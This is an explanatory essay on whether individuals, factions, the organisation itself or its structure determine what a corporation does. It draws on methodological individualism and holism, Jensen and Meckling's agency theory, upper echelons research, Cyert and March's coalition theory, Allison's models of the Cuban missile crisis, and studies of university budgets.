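# Structure and agency in corporations: do individuals, factions or the organisation itself decide what a company does?

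## What the dispute is about

What a company does might be explained by the choices of particular people, a contest between groups inside it, the company itself acting on its own aims, or rules and pressures that nobody controls. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and lawyers have all worked on the question, mostly in separate literatures. The question grows out of an older argument about how to explain social events in general. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1895 that social facts must be explained by earlier social facts, not by what goes on in individual minds. His German contemporary Max Weber started from the actions of individual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* names Weber as the main figure on the side opposed to Durkheim's.

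Suppose three executives run a firm that has a new product ready. Two of them oppose launching it, but the firm launches it anyway. What explains the launch?

One answer is that the executive who wanted the launch got it by persuading, outmanoeuvring or outlasting the other two. Another is that a group inside the firm, perhaps the sales staff and engineers who had spent two years on the product, had enough allies and enough of the budget to get its way. Some philosophers would say the firm itself decided, through a procedure that turns its members' views into a decision that may differ from what most of them want. Many sociologists would doubt that anyone decided much, because the launch date had been in the annual plan for a year, shops had set aside shelf space, a competitor was about to move, and the staff were following their usual autumn routine.

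A committee that votes separately on each reason for a launch can approve a launch that most of its members oppose, so the case is less strange than it looks. Some of the four answers compete, but others are answers to different questions.

### The parts of a corporation

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, owe debts and be sued in its own name. Its shareholders own shares in it, not its buildings or patents, and ordinarily they can lose only what they paid for the shares. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the other executives run the business from day to day.

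A board cannot decide everything, so it authorises the executives to act within limits. They in turn authorise managers, and so on down to the clerk who may sign for orders up to a certain sum. An act within this delegated authority generally counts in law as the corporation's. In the example, suppose the board has left product launches to the three executives jointly, so none of them may order one alone. The board could still overrule them, and the shareholders could replace the board.

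A corporation's status as a legal person does not show whether it is an agent in any richer sense. A shell company with no staff is as much a legal person as a carmaker with a hundred thousand workers, but nobody thinks the shell company has beliefs.

### Structure and agency

Agency is the capacity to form aims and beliefs and to act on them. People have it, and whether corporations do is part of the dispute. Social theorists often use the word more narrowly, for people's capacity to choose against the pressure of their circumstances. Structure means the lasting rules, roles, routines, incentives and distributions of resources within which people in an organisation act. The executives' job descriptions, their voting procedure, the bonus scheme and the annual plan are all part of the firm's structure. An executive who votes against a launch that would have doubled her bonus is exercising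 agency in the social theorists' sense.

*Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) sets out two opposed views of how much freedom structure leaves people within a single organisation. In the first, an organisation consists of roles, each with the same duties and expectations whoever fills it. The firm selects and trains people to fit these roles, and managers mostly react to changes in the market or technology by adjusting the organisation. In the second, people in power create and arrange the roles and departments for their own purposes, and can often bargain with the outside world instead of adapting to it. Someone who takes the first view would expect the launch to go ahead even if the board replaced all three executives, while someone who takes the second would want to know who drew up the annual plan and what they hoped to get from it.

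Either view is hard to hold in a pure form. Astley and Van de Ven cite an argument by the management scholar John Child, who granted in 1972 that a firm badly fitted to its circumstances will perform worse, and that this constrains its managers. But he argued that people also decide how much performance is enough, and may set that level low enough to leave room for other goals. So executives who say the market left them no choice are assuming a profit target that somebody chose. The sociologists Michel Crozier and Erhard Friedberg compared life in an organisation to a game in which players choose their own strategies and can bend the rules a little, but have to keep to most of them if they want to win. Anthony Giddens and Margaret Archer built theories on how structure and choice shape each other.

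### Factions and individuals

People who argue about a particular company often ask whether one person or a faction was behind a decision. That question is different from the one about structure and agency, but the two are easy to confuse.

A faction is a lasting group inside an organisation whose members share an interest or outlook and act together to advance it. A coalition is an alliance of individuals or factions with enough combined power to decide what the organisation does. Factions act through the choices of their members, who lobby, trade favours and withhold bad news. Someone who credits the launch to the product's backers in sales and engineering is still explaining it by what individuals wanted and did. Astley and Van de Ven accordingly group the view of the organisation as a "shifting coalition" with explanations based on individual action, and contrast it with the view of the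 organisation as one coherent system.

Yet structure helps to create the faction. Suppose that sales staff earn a bonus on every new product, while support staff spend the following year answering complaints about it. Whoever designed the pay scheme probably never meant to create two camps, but a new recruit to either department will hear one side of the argument every day and have a financial reason to believe it. If the executive who favours the launch is moved from sales to support, she may come to oppose it. An observer who watches the faction's members manoeuvre will see agency, while one who asks why these people ended up on the same side will see structure.

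Individuals and factions differ partly in scale, and the scale at which an observer studies decisions can mislead. Astley and Van de Ven made this criticism of theories about whole populations of firms, in which the environment appears to decide everything. Anyone who looks at thousands of firms at once will see little of what any single firm chose. Similarly, an observer who tracks only departments within a company will not see quarrels between individuals, and cannot infer from this that the individuals had no choice.

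Roles also cause confusion, because people disagree about whether "the head of sales pushed it through" is an explanation in terms of an individual. Many methodological individualists, who hold that social outcomes should be explained by the actions, beliefs and aims of individuals, would say it is, because a role is a property of the person who has it. Methodological holists, who think that some explanations have to mention social things such as institutions and rules, tend to say it isn't, because nobody can be head of sales without a firm that has a sales department. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism, the two camps often talk past each other because they draw the line between individual and social explanations differently.

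### What exists, what explains and who is to blame

People tend to confuse three questions about the launch. Did any agent besides the firm's members act? Is the launch best predicted and explained by describing people, factions, the firm or its surroundings? And who is to blame if the product injures customers?

The parties agree on more of the first question than one might expect, because nearly all of them accept supervenience, the principle that there can be no difference in a group without some difference in its members or their relations. The economist Robert Sugden (2015), in *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences*, gives the example of a scree slope, the mass of broken rock at the foot of a mountain. The slope has a gradient, though no single rock does, and the gradient cannot change unless some of the rocks change or move. Similarly, the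 firm cannot go from launching the product to shelving it unless somebody votes, signs or believes something different, or the relations between people change. The dependence runs in only one direction, since many arrangements of rocks give the same gradient, and many different meetings, with different people present, could have ended in the same launch.

Someone can accept all this and still think that the firm is an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups are agents, but they also write, in a passage Sugden quotes, that "no group agent can act without one or more of its members acting". They claim that members who stand in the right relations make up an agent. Very few people still hold the older idea that nations or societies have powers of their own which override those of the people in them.

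The remaining dispute is over how much a firm depends on things other than people. Ontological individualism holds that facts about individuals fully determine social facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), it is a common assumption that has recently come under attack. The philosopher Brian Epstein, in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, calls it "almost universally accepted" and argues that it is false. In one of his examples, which Sugden retells, facts about Starbucks seem to depend on its employees, but also on its espresso machines, business licence and ledgers. In another, a legislature's decisions depend on how its members vote and on the rule for counting the votes, which the legislature typically did not set.

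The second example applies directly to the launch. If a rule that lets any one of the three executives go ahead replaces a simple majority vote, the firm's decision changes even though their opinions stay the same. So the executives' opinions alone do not determine what the firm does. An individualist can reply that the decision also depends on the directors who wrote the rule and the staff who obey it. (One can likewise ask whether the properties of the US Senate depend on the senators alone or on the country's whole population.) Machines and licences are harder to include in this way. Sugden finds the counterexamples sensible enough, but doubts that a thesis about all social facts everywhere is precise enough to be clearly true or false, and sees no sign that social scientists' belief in it has damaged their work. The disagreement matters little here, because Epstein's firm still depends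 on its members, as well as on some other things.

The disagreement starts with explanation. A regularity at the higher level can be good science even if there is no agent at that level, as in Sugden's other example, road traffic. On a given road, speed and flow are related in a predictable way. The relation is not a property of any single vehicle, and engineers can use it without following individual drivers or supposing that traffic has intentions. Similarly, someone could hold that firms in a certain industry launch products in autumn because retailers place their orders then, without believing that firms have minds.

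The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains that Weber focused on individuals because he thought we can understand an action by grasping the motive behind it. In his view, we do not really understand larger events until we know why the people involved act as they do. "The firm launched because its rival had" would leave him asking who feared the rival, and what they feared. Some individualists will accept that sentence as a stopgap until somebody can explain the launch in terms of people. Most holists today are moderates who want explanations in terms of both organisations and individuals, and some of them deny that the stopgap always needs replacing. Weber's reason favours individuals only if nothing else has motives, so this is one place where the question of what exists does affect the question of what explains.

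Supervenience gives individualists another argument. If what the members do fixes everything the firm does, then the members seem to cause all of it, and the firm's "decision" is a label with no causal role of its own. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, reply that a higher-level explanation becomes necessary when a social regularity is robust to changes in the individual attitudes and behaviour that produce it. Suppose the firm would have gone ahead with a launch under any three executives the board might plausibly have hired. Then even a complete record of what the actual three said to each other misses the reason for the launch. The record would explain the launch if one different appointment would have stopped it. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on evidence about what would have happened otherwise, and there is no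 reason to expect the same answer for every corporate decision.

Explaining why a company acted does not settle who is to blame. One observer might think that the firm is nothing but its people and that the annual plan and the competition explain the launch, but still blame the executive who favoured it for the injuries, because she had read the test results and kept quiet. Another might also deny that firms are agents and trace the launch to the executive's ambition, but still want a court to fine the company, because it has the money and can change its procedures. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes a different combination of views, which he and Pettit defend. They hold that social scientists often do well to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, that group agency nevertheless has "individualistic" foundations, and that what follows for responsibility is a further question.

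The answers partly depend on each other, though. A company can be fined as long as it is a legal person with assets. Morally blaming the company itself, over and above anyone in it, seems to require that it could have chosen otherwise, so such blame is hard to make sense of for anyone who denies that corporations are agents. Anyone who explains the launch by routine still has to say whether somebody could have interrupted the routine and knew enough to have a reason to.

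## The case that individuals decide

Max Weber argued for explaining social events, including what companies do, through individual people. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that sociologists must treat states, associations and business corporations as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular people do. He saw no harm in talking about such bodies as if they were persons who make plans and suffer losses. Weber's approach is called methodological individualism, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1908.

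### What the doctrine asks for

An individualist explanation of the launch must trace it to people's actions. Weber used "action" only for behaviour to which the person attaches a meaning, such as apologising for a cough, but not the cough itself.

An individualist can explain a company's decision without finding out what each executive was thinking. Weber thought sociologists should work with a simplified model of a person who acts rationally, and treat emotional conduct as a departure from it. "Anyone with that bonus would have voted for the launch" is therefore a good individualist explanation, even though it names nobody.

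The economist Friedrich Hayek, who took up Weber's doctrine in the 1940s, was especially interested in outcomes that nobody intends. If the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost, Hayek thought we don't understand the correlation until we know that an early frost shrinks the harvest, so farmers compete less to sell and buyers compete more to buy. He also described how a path forms in a wood. The first walker picks the easiest way through and clears it slightly, which makes the same route easier for the next walker, and eventually there is a path that nobody planned. A firm's habit of launching products in autumn could form the same way. One manager might pick October because shops are restocking, and her successor might keep to it because the shops have come to expect it.

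The philosopher Karl Popper and his former student J.W.N. Watkins made the doctrine better known but harder to defend. Weber and Hayek stopped at individuals because only people have motives to understand, but Popper denied that understanding plays any special role in social science. He thought social scientists look for causes and test predictions as natural scientists do, and if so, it is not obvious why the causes have to be individual ones. Watkins called an explanation of one large-scale fact by another, such as inflation by full employment, "half-way". He held that we reach "rock-bottom" only when we can deduce the large-scale fact from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. But he allowed that half-way explanations can be true, and sometimes they seem to be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of violent crime in the United States,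 which fell steeply in the 1990s. If statisticians could show that the cause was a smaller share of young men in the population, that would be a discovery, and learning what individual offenders had been thinking might add nothing to it.

So the demand is too strong as a rule for all of social science. It works better as a precaution against the mistake of assuming that members of a group have a reason to bring about whatever is in the group's interest. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster accused Marxists of making this mistake when they claimed that capitalists keep a pool of workers unemployed to hold wages down. A capitalist who holds back from hiring gives up profit, while the benefit of lower wages goes mostly to his rivals, so it is hard to see why he would do it.

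People can easily make the same mistake about companies. Suppose several engineers know that a new product has a fault. The firm would gain if they reported it, but each engineer would get only a small part of that gain and might lose a promotion by speaking up. An observer who considers the engineers one at a time will be much less surprised by their silence than one who thinks of the firm as a single person and expects the executives to hear of the fault.

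### Selfishness and isolation

Critics often take individualism to mean that people are selfish, or that they form their characters alone. The second idea appears in the work of Thomas Hobbes, who proposed in the seventeenth century to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. This approach is usually called atomism. Its adherents hope to describe human psychology completely before bringing in society, and then to deduce what happens when such people meet.

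Weber's doctrine doesn't require people to be isolated or selfish, because it leaves open what they want and where they learned to want it. Hayek (1948) said that individualism starts from people whose whole character depends on living in society, and called the belief that it assumes isolated people the "silliest of the common misunderstandings". If one executive votes against the launch because she worries about the customers, her worry explains the vote just as well as greed would. Weber also warned against confusing an individualistic method with an individualistic system of values.

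One can insist on explaining events through people's actions without holding any particular theory of how people choose. But Elster conflated this doctrine with rational choice theory, in which people choose whatever best serves their goals, and many social scientists came to treat the two as one. The most influential individualist account of the corporation also comes from economists who assume that everyone in it tries to do as well as possible by their own standards.

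### The nexus of contracts

Economists had long treated the firm as a black box that maximises profit. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) objected that this was really a theory of markets in which firms appear, and that it did not explain how people with conflicting aims would together maximise profit. They proposed that a corporation is a legal fiction which serves as "a nexus for a set of contracting relationships among individuals".

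A nexus here is a common party to many agreements. The engineers, the bank, the suppliers and the customers each have a contract with the firm, written or unwritten, so they needn't make contracts with one another. Jensen and Meckling therefore saw little point in asking what is inside the firm and what is outside it. For example, a customer whose purchase breaks down often has a right to compensation, so her contract with the firm outlasts the sale. They also sided with economists who doubted that authority holds a firm together. On this view, an employee who follows orders is keeping her side of a bargain.

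They compared the firm's behaviour to that of a market. Nobody decides the price of wheat. It emerges from the dealings of people who want opposite things, and hardly anyone is tempted to ask what the wheat market intends. Jensen and Meckling thought that people who ask whether a firm has a social responsibility are making exactly this error, because the firm's conduct is likewise the outcome of many people's bargains. (Philosophers from Hobbes to Manuel Velasquez have denied on other grounds that a corporation is an agent.)

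The comparison fits some corporate behaviour better than others. How much a firm pays its welders, or how much it borrows, may well emerge from bargaining, roughly as a price does. The comparison fits the launch less well, because the three executives have to reach one answer and act on it together, using a procedure for settling disagreements. Jensen and Meckling's market has no such procedure, and wheat traders never have to agree on anything as a group.

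### Why firms do things no owner wanted

The more useful part of their theory concerns delegation. In economics, an agency relationship is a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and make some of the decisions. "Agent" here means a representative, not an agent in the philosophers' sense. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes do things the principal would not have chosen.

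Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Principals pay for monitoring, which includes budget limits and pay schemes as well as inspection. Agents pay for bonding, meaning guarantees that they will not harm the principal. Neither works perfectly, so agents still make some harmful decisions, and the residual loss is what the principal loses from those decisions.

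Jensen and Meckling's basic case is an owner who runs his own firm and likes thick carpets. While he owns all of it, a dollar spent on carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he buys a little more carpet. Investors can foresee this. Suppose that a firm would be worth $10 million under a sole owner, but only $9 million once he has sold 40 percent and begun to spend more on himself. Investors will then pay $3.6 million for their 40 percent, not $4 million. The owner ends up with that $3.6 million and shares worth $5.4 million, so he bears the whole $1 million fall in value himself. This gives him a reason to invite restrictions on his own conduct, which is how Jensen and Meckling explain why managers voluntarily hire outside auditors. A manager with a small stake also has less reason to take the trouble of finding profitable new ventures,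 and they suspected that this did more damage than spending on things like carpets.

The same reasoning can explain a decision that leaves every shareholder worse off. Suppose a manager owns 1 percent of a firm and receives a bonus of 5 percent of the profit on any project she approves, with no penalty for losses. She is considering a project that costs $10 million. It has a 40 percent chance of bringing in $18 million and a 60 percent chance of bringing in $3 million.

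| | Project succeeds (40%) | Project fails (60%) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's profit before the bonus | $8,000,000 | −$7,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Manager's bonus | $400,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Effect on her 1 percent stake | $76,000 | −$70,000 | −$11,600 |
| Manager's total | $476,000 | −$70,000 | $148,400 |

On average the project loses $1 million, or $1.16 million after the firm pays the bonus, but it is worth about $148,000 to the manager. If she cares only about the money and doesn't mind the risk, she approves it. She would need to own about 14 percent of the firm before her share of the loss outweighed her bonus.

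The owners could change the scheme so that she pays 5 percent of any loss. She would then lose $50,000 on average from the project and would turn it down. But one bad outcome might leave her owing the firm $350,000, and few managers would accept such terms without a much higher salary. The owners could instead pay for an independent review of her projects, but a review good enough to catch this one might cost $1.5 million, more than the loss it would prevent. They may also want to keep the bonus because on most projects it encourages her to look for profits. So the firm goes ahead with a project that no outside shareholder would have voted for, even though the owners set her pay sensibly and she responded sensibly to it.

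Agency theory predicts the approval from the terms of one contract, whereas someone who thinks of the firm as a profit-maximiser has to explain it as a mistake. Jensen and Meckling add that the same problem recurs at every level of management, because the chief executive cannot fully control the divisional heads he depends on, who can divert some of the firm's resources to their own ends.

### From an executive's experience to a firm's strategy

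Upper echelons theory tries to explain why two managers with the same contract and the same information behave differently, which agency theory gives no reason to expect. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that the backgrounds of top managers partially predict a company's strategy and its results. Much of organisation theory at the time held that managers mattered little, because firms change slowly and their surroundings constrain them (Newcastle University, *Upper Echelons Theory*).

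Hambrick and Mason started from bounded rationality, the idea that people have too little knowledge and computing power to find the best answer to a complicated problem. An executive faces far more information than she can take in, and her experience and values filter it in three stages. They first limit her field of vision, the parts of the firm and the market she pays attention to. She then notices only some of what is there, and interprets what she notices using ideas she already has. She bases her strategic choice on that interpretation.

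Suppose the executive who favours the launch spent fifteen years in sales. She talks to retailers every week and rarely visits the repair centre. After reading a long market report, she remembers the page about a competitor's plans and sees them as a threat, because she lost two large customers the last time a rival moved first. A colleague who came up through production might read the same report, notice the warranty costs, and take the rival's haste as a sign that its product will be unreliable. Both could be honest and well informed and have the same bonus, yet vote in opposite ways.

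Researchers can seldom give chief executives psychological tests, so they mostly use age, education and career history as stand-ins for experience and values. Many of their results fit the theory. Younger managers are more willing to change strategy and invest in research. Executives from production or accounting tend to emphasise efficiency, while those from marketing or research favour innovation and growth. Firms with narcissistic chief executives made more acquisitions and had more extreme results, good and bad, though on average they performed about as well as other firms. This suggests that an executive's personality may change what a company does without much affecting its average performance.

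The stand-ins are crude, however, and a correlation between a manager's age and a firm's strategy doesn't show that the three-stage filter produced it. Selection could also produce such correlations. A board that has already decided on drastic change may hire an outsider to carry it out, and the new chief executive's background will then predict the new strategy only because the directors wanted both. Directors are individuals too, so this case is consistent with the general doctrine that individuals decide, but it doesn't support Hambrick and Mason's theory, which traces strategy to how executives see things.

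Later work in this tradition also identified where individuals matter less. The Newcastle University review calls managerial discretion, or how much freedom executives have to act, the most notable refinement of the theory. Top managers' traits influenced changes of strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas, and chief executives' traits affected performance more in the United States than in Japan. Nobody in this literature seems to hold that executives' personalities matter equally everywhere. How much a company's results depend on its chief executive is a separate, disputed statistical question.

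### Aims that come with the job

If an executive changes her mind about the launch when she moves from sales to support, then perhaps her post explains her vote and she only casts it. Upper echelons research gives this objection some support. Several of the traits that best fit the theory, such as a career in production or long service in one firm, describe positions a person has held, so a manager who came to value efficiency during twenty years in a factory learned it from an organisation.

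Individualists can reply that the origin of an aim is separate from its effect. A man who learned to love music from his mother still buys a concert ticket because he wants to hear the music. Hayek assumed that society forms people's characters. A post also rarely determines everything its holder wants, or it would not matter whom the board appointed.

But sometimes it makes very little difference who holds the job, and granting this weakens the reply. In the bonus example, the project would still go ahead if the manager were replaced by anyone else who cares only about the money, but she would turn it down herself if her bonus were rewritten. That meets List and Spiekermann's condition for needing a higher-level explanation.

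Jensen and Meckling's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. An individual decides, and her motive explains why, but the pay scheme, which is part of the firm's structure, made the difference. Upper echelons theory at least seeks evidence that someone else in the same post would have acted differently.

### Rules inside the explanation

Another objection concerns the words individualists use to describe people. In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (1968) arranged facts about individuals on a scale from the least to the most social. Brain states are at one end. Next come aggression and gratification, which require a mind but no institutions, and then co-operation, power and esteem, which require other people. At the other end are cashing cheques, saluting and voting, which make sense only where there are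 banks, armies and elections.

Lukes then asked which of these facts an individualist may use. If the individualist may use only the less social ones, the doctrine excludes most of the explanations that ordinary people, historians and sociologists give. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, in which a Martian sees a man mark a piece of paper handed to him through iron bars, and is baffled until he learns that the man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip. Describing the two men's brains or appetites would not have helped him. But if the individualist may also mention tellers and withdrawals, Lukes saw no point in a rule that permits talk of the bank teller but not of the bank. He wrote that the institution is still in the explanation, merely "swept under the carpet".

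The best individualist reply is that rules and roles consist of other people's past actions and of what people expect each other to do next. Hayek's formula, which Lukes quotes, refers to actions "directed toward other people and guided by their expected behaviour". For example, a clerk may sign for orders only up to a certain sum. The directors once approved this limit, managers have since sent back orders that exceeded it, and suppliers expect the accounts department to refuse a larger invoice. If everybody stopped expecting anyone to enforce the limit, it would have no effect. People can also work around a rule they cannot change, as when committee members vote strategically, against their real opinions, to get the outcome they prefer.

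This strongly supports the view that rules have no force apart from people, but it doesn't show that an explanation can leave rules out. The supplier's expectation is about an accounts department, so it is hard to describe without mentioning one. Tracing the history of the limit doesn't help much either, because the directors who approved it were directors under earlier rules, which people had made under still earlier ones. The regress would end only with people who had no institutions at all, like Hobbes's mushroom men, and Weber and Hayek both rejected that starting point.

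Some individualists had already conceded much of this. Watkins allowed explanations to cite people's "situations" and their relations with each other, and Lukes found it difficult to see why Watkins and Popper still called the doctrine individualism. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge in a footnote that statutes, courts and police powers determine which contracts people can make and enforce, so the nexus of contracts they describe depends on a state. *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (2021) argues that widely accepted kinds of individualist explanation span several levels, which makes it misleading to describe the dispute as one about the right level of explanation.

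Others think that structure is itself a cause. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2* discusses a view of this kind, using the example of tax collection. If a certain way of organising tax offices leads to corruption among the collectors wherever governments try it, then, on this view, we can cite the organisation as a cause without examining anyone's motives. An individualist will answer that the structure produces corruption only because collectors want money and expect not to be caught. The other side can accept that and still point out that a government with corrupt collectors would do better to reorganise its tax offices than to replace the collectors.

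Individualists can still reject explanations in which a firm's needs bring about an act that nobody had a reason to perform. If someone says that the safety checks lapsed because the company had to cut costs, an individualist can fairly ask who stopped doing them and what that person hoped to gain or feared.

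## The case that factions decide

People in a firm usually want incompatible things, and the political scientist James March built a theory on this observation. In *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962), and with the economist Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), he argued that a firm is an alliance of people and groups who disagree about what it should do, and that their bargaining produces its policies.

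Cyert and March agreed with the individualists that only individuals have aims. The economist Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". But a theory of what firms decide seems to need some account of what they are trying to do. March rejected two such accounts. One takes the owner's aim as the firm's and treats wages as the price of everyone else's cooperation. The other supposes that everybody shares some overarching aim, such as the firm's long-term success. March wrote that an executive cannot end a conflict by "simple payments to the participants and agreement on a superordinate goal". A salary gets the head of sales to come to work and follow most instructions, but it doesn't change her opinion that the firm keeps too little stock. The head of finance can share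 her wish for long-term success and still think the firm keeps far too much.

March therefore described the executive as a political broker, who has to find terms that enough of these people will accept. He and Cyert had the impression that most managers put much more effort into managing their own coalition than into dealing with the outside world. Most economists' models leave this work out. As Gibbons points out, they assume that whatever the boss decides happens. The management writer Chester Barnard had already observed in 1938 that executives in good organisations don't issue orders that people will not obey.

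### How a firm acts with its conflicts unresolved

The sales, production and finance departments of a manufacturer may disagree about how much finished stock to keep. Sales wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait. Production wants long runs of each model because changing over the machines is slow, and long runs build up stock. Finance wants low stock because the firm has to borrow to pay for it.

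The chief executive can win support with what Cyert and March called side payments. These may be money, authority, personal treatment or, very often, promises about policy. If she needs the head of production's backing for a new product, for example, she might promise that he can keep his long production runs for two years. She gives up nothing today, but the promise settles part of the firm's stock policy, although they were not discussing stock. Cyert and March thought that firms acquire their aims mainly through bargains like this one. Unlike cash, which only divides up the profits, a promise about policy also affects how large they will be. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance.

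Nobody has to reconcile all these bargains, because the firm divides the problem among its departments. Sales looks after delivery times, production after the schedule and finance after the bank loan, and each department's staff do what makes sense for their own target. Cyert and March called this local rationality. Staff can be rational in this sense and still make another department's work harder.

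The targets are compatible only because they are loose. Departments follow acceptable-level rules, which means they stop looking once they find a result that is good enough. Suppose sales is content if 95 percent of orders go out within a week, which takes at least $14 million of stock. Production's long runs leave at least $16 million of goods in the warehouse, and finance's borrowing limit allows up to $20 million. Any figure between $16 million and $20 million satisfies all three, so if last year's was $18 million, the firm will probably keep it, and nobody will work out whether $17 million would be more profitable. To do that, the departments would have to agree on what a late delivery costs compared with a changeover, which is the sort of thing they disagree about.

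Now suppose interest rates rise and finance lowers its ceiling to $15 million. The firm may still avoid a quarrel if it has slack, Cyert and March's word for what coalition members receive beyond the minimum needed to keep them in the coalition. Say the firm has been paying for a half-empty second warehouse and a generous travel budget. Giving these up would reduce what it borrows for other things, so finance could allow $16 million of stock after all. Firms build up slack in good years, often without planning to, and use it up in bad ones.

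Once the slack is gone, no level of stock suits everybody, and managers may attend to the firm's goals one after another. In January the bank complains, and the chief executive orders stock down to $13 million. By May deliveries are late and a large customer is threatening to leave, so she tells production to fill the warehouses. By the following January the bank is complaining again. Cyert and March compared this to politicians who, pressed to go both left and right, do first one and then the other. Switching back and forth wastes money, but the departments never have to decide whose demands matter more. Cyert and March called the whole arrangement the quasi-resolution of conflict.

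Managers sometimes weigh their goals together rather than taking them in turn. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, describes work by Gaba and Greve on airlines, which have to weigh safety against profit when deciding whether to replace aircraft models that have poor safety records. The airlines responded more strongly to a poor safety record when profits were low, apparently because an accident could have put a struggling company out of business. Their managers seem to have considered both goals and given priority to survival.

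Conflict also affects what people tell each other. Cyert and March expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and the recipients to correct for it. If sales always forecasts 12,000 orders when it expects 10,000, production will learn to plan for 10,000 and the slant will do no harm. But if a new head of sales honestly forecasts 10,000, production will plan for about 8,300 and the firm will run out of stock, although everyone has behaved reasonably. Gibbons thinks the best question to take from March is why organisations would be less rational than their members, and this is one way it can happen.

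A theory with this many devices can accommodate almost anything. It can explain steady stock by saying that the departments have found an acceptable level, or swings in stock by saying that managers are attending to one goal at a time. It makes a definite prediction only when a researcher knows the departments' targets beforehand and can estimate how much slack is left. At least one field study has also had a disappointing result. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget* followed the managers whose decisions affected the staffing of a data processing department, and reports less bargaining than hypothesised.

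### Allison's three models

The best-known use of these ideas outside business is Allison's (1969) study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains the American blockade of Cuba three times, each time with different assumptions about how a government acts. In the rational policy model, the government is a single actor, and explaining an action means showing what aim it served. In the organisational process model, the action is the output of large organisations following their standard procedures. In the bureaucratic politics model, it results from bargaining among officials who have different aims and unequal power.

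Allison compared the analyst to someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. At first, she will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, she may suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving the pieces, each following its own fixed routine. Or she may see a black rook contribute to the loss of a black knight with no gain to black, while the rook becomes the chief guard of the "palace" on its side of the board. That would suggest that several players with different aims are bargaining over each move.

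In the case of the three executives and the new product, an analyst who treats the firm as a single actor would look for the purpose of the launch, perhaps to get in ahead of the competitor, and would read the market forecasts. An analyst of organisational process would read the annual plan and find out which department booked the shelf space, and when. An analyst of bargaining would ask what each executive stood to gain and what the others had promised her. Sometimes the evidence can help decide between these accounts. If the competitor withdrew its product in August and the firm still launched in October, getting in ahead of the competitor is a poor explanation. A strategy paper written a week after the decision is probably weak evidence of the executives' reasons.

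Allison thought the missile crisis was a telling example because it seemed to fit the single-actor model so well, with a few men deciding under an extreme threat. If procedures and bargaining mattered even there, they probably matter more in ordinary business. But the historian Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis, written with Philip Zelikow, does not explain it and leaves some of the models' conceptual problems unsolved. According to Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, Allison and Zelikow think their analysis also applies inside organisations, particularly in unpredictable surroundings.

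### Who gets the money and the top job

Budgets are useful for studying departments' power because they leave records and one department's gain is often another's loss. Pfeffer and Salancik (1974), in *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, studied 29 departments of the University of Illinois over 13 years. They asked department heads to rate every department's power and counted each department's seats on the main university committees. Both measures predicted a department's share of the budget, even after controlling for workload, national rank and faculty size. The more powerful a department was, the less its resources rose and fell with the amount of teaching it did.

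Powerful departments were mostly the ones that brought in outside money. The heads' ratings of power correlated at 0.72 (where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none) with a department's share of restricted funds, which came largely from grants and contracts, but at only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching. Power also mattered more when resources were scarce. It correlated at 0.58 with a department's share of graduate fellowships, which the heads considered very scarce, and at 0.15 with its share of summer fellowships for faculty, which they considered easier to get.

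Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found something similar in 30 units of the University of Minnesota. When state funding grew generously, a unit's budget increase depended partly on its workload. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, workload made no clear difference, but units with an outside advisory board did better. This fits Cyert and March's idea that slack reduces conflict. But committee seats, which had predicted budgets well at Illinois, brought no advantage at Minnesota in lean years and were associated with slightly smaller increases in good ones. An advisory board may also be a sign of power, or only of useful contacts outside the university. Universities also suit the theory better than companies do, because professors have tenure and departments rarely close, so a losing side can fight again the next year. In a company, the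 chief executive can abolish a department that causes her trouble.

The best-known evidence on large companies comes from a 1987 article by the sociologist Neil Fligstein on the power struggle inside firms. He traced the career backgrounds of the presidents of the hundred largest American corporations at ten-year intervals from 1919 to 1979. Early on, most had founded the firm or come up through manufacturing. A growing number then came from sales and marketing, and in the last decades of the period, from finance. Fligstein argued that the top job goes to people from whichever department can claim to solve the firm's most pressing problem. After a change in antitrust law in 1950 made it harder to buy competitors, large firms grew by buying businesses in unrelated industries, and finance staff had methods for comparing a food company with a maker of machine parts.

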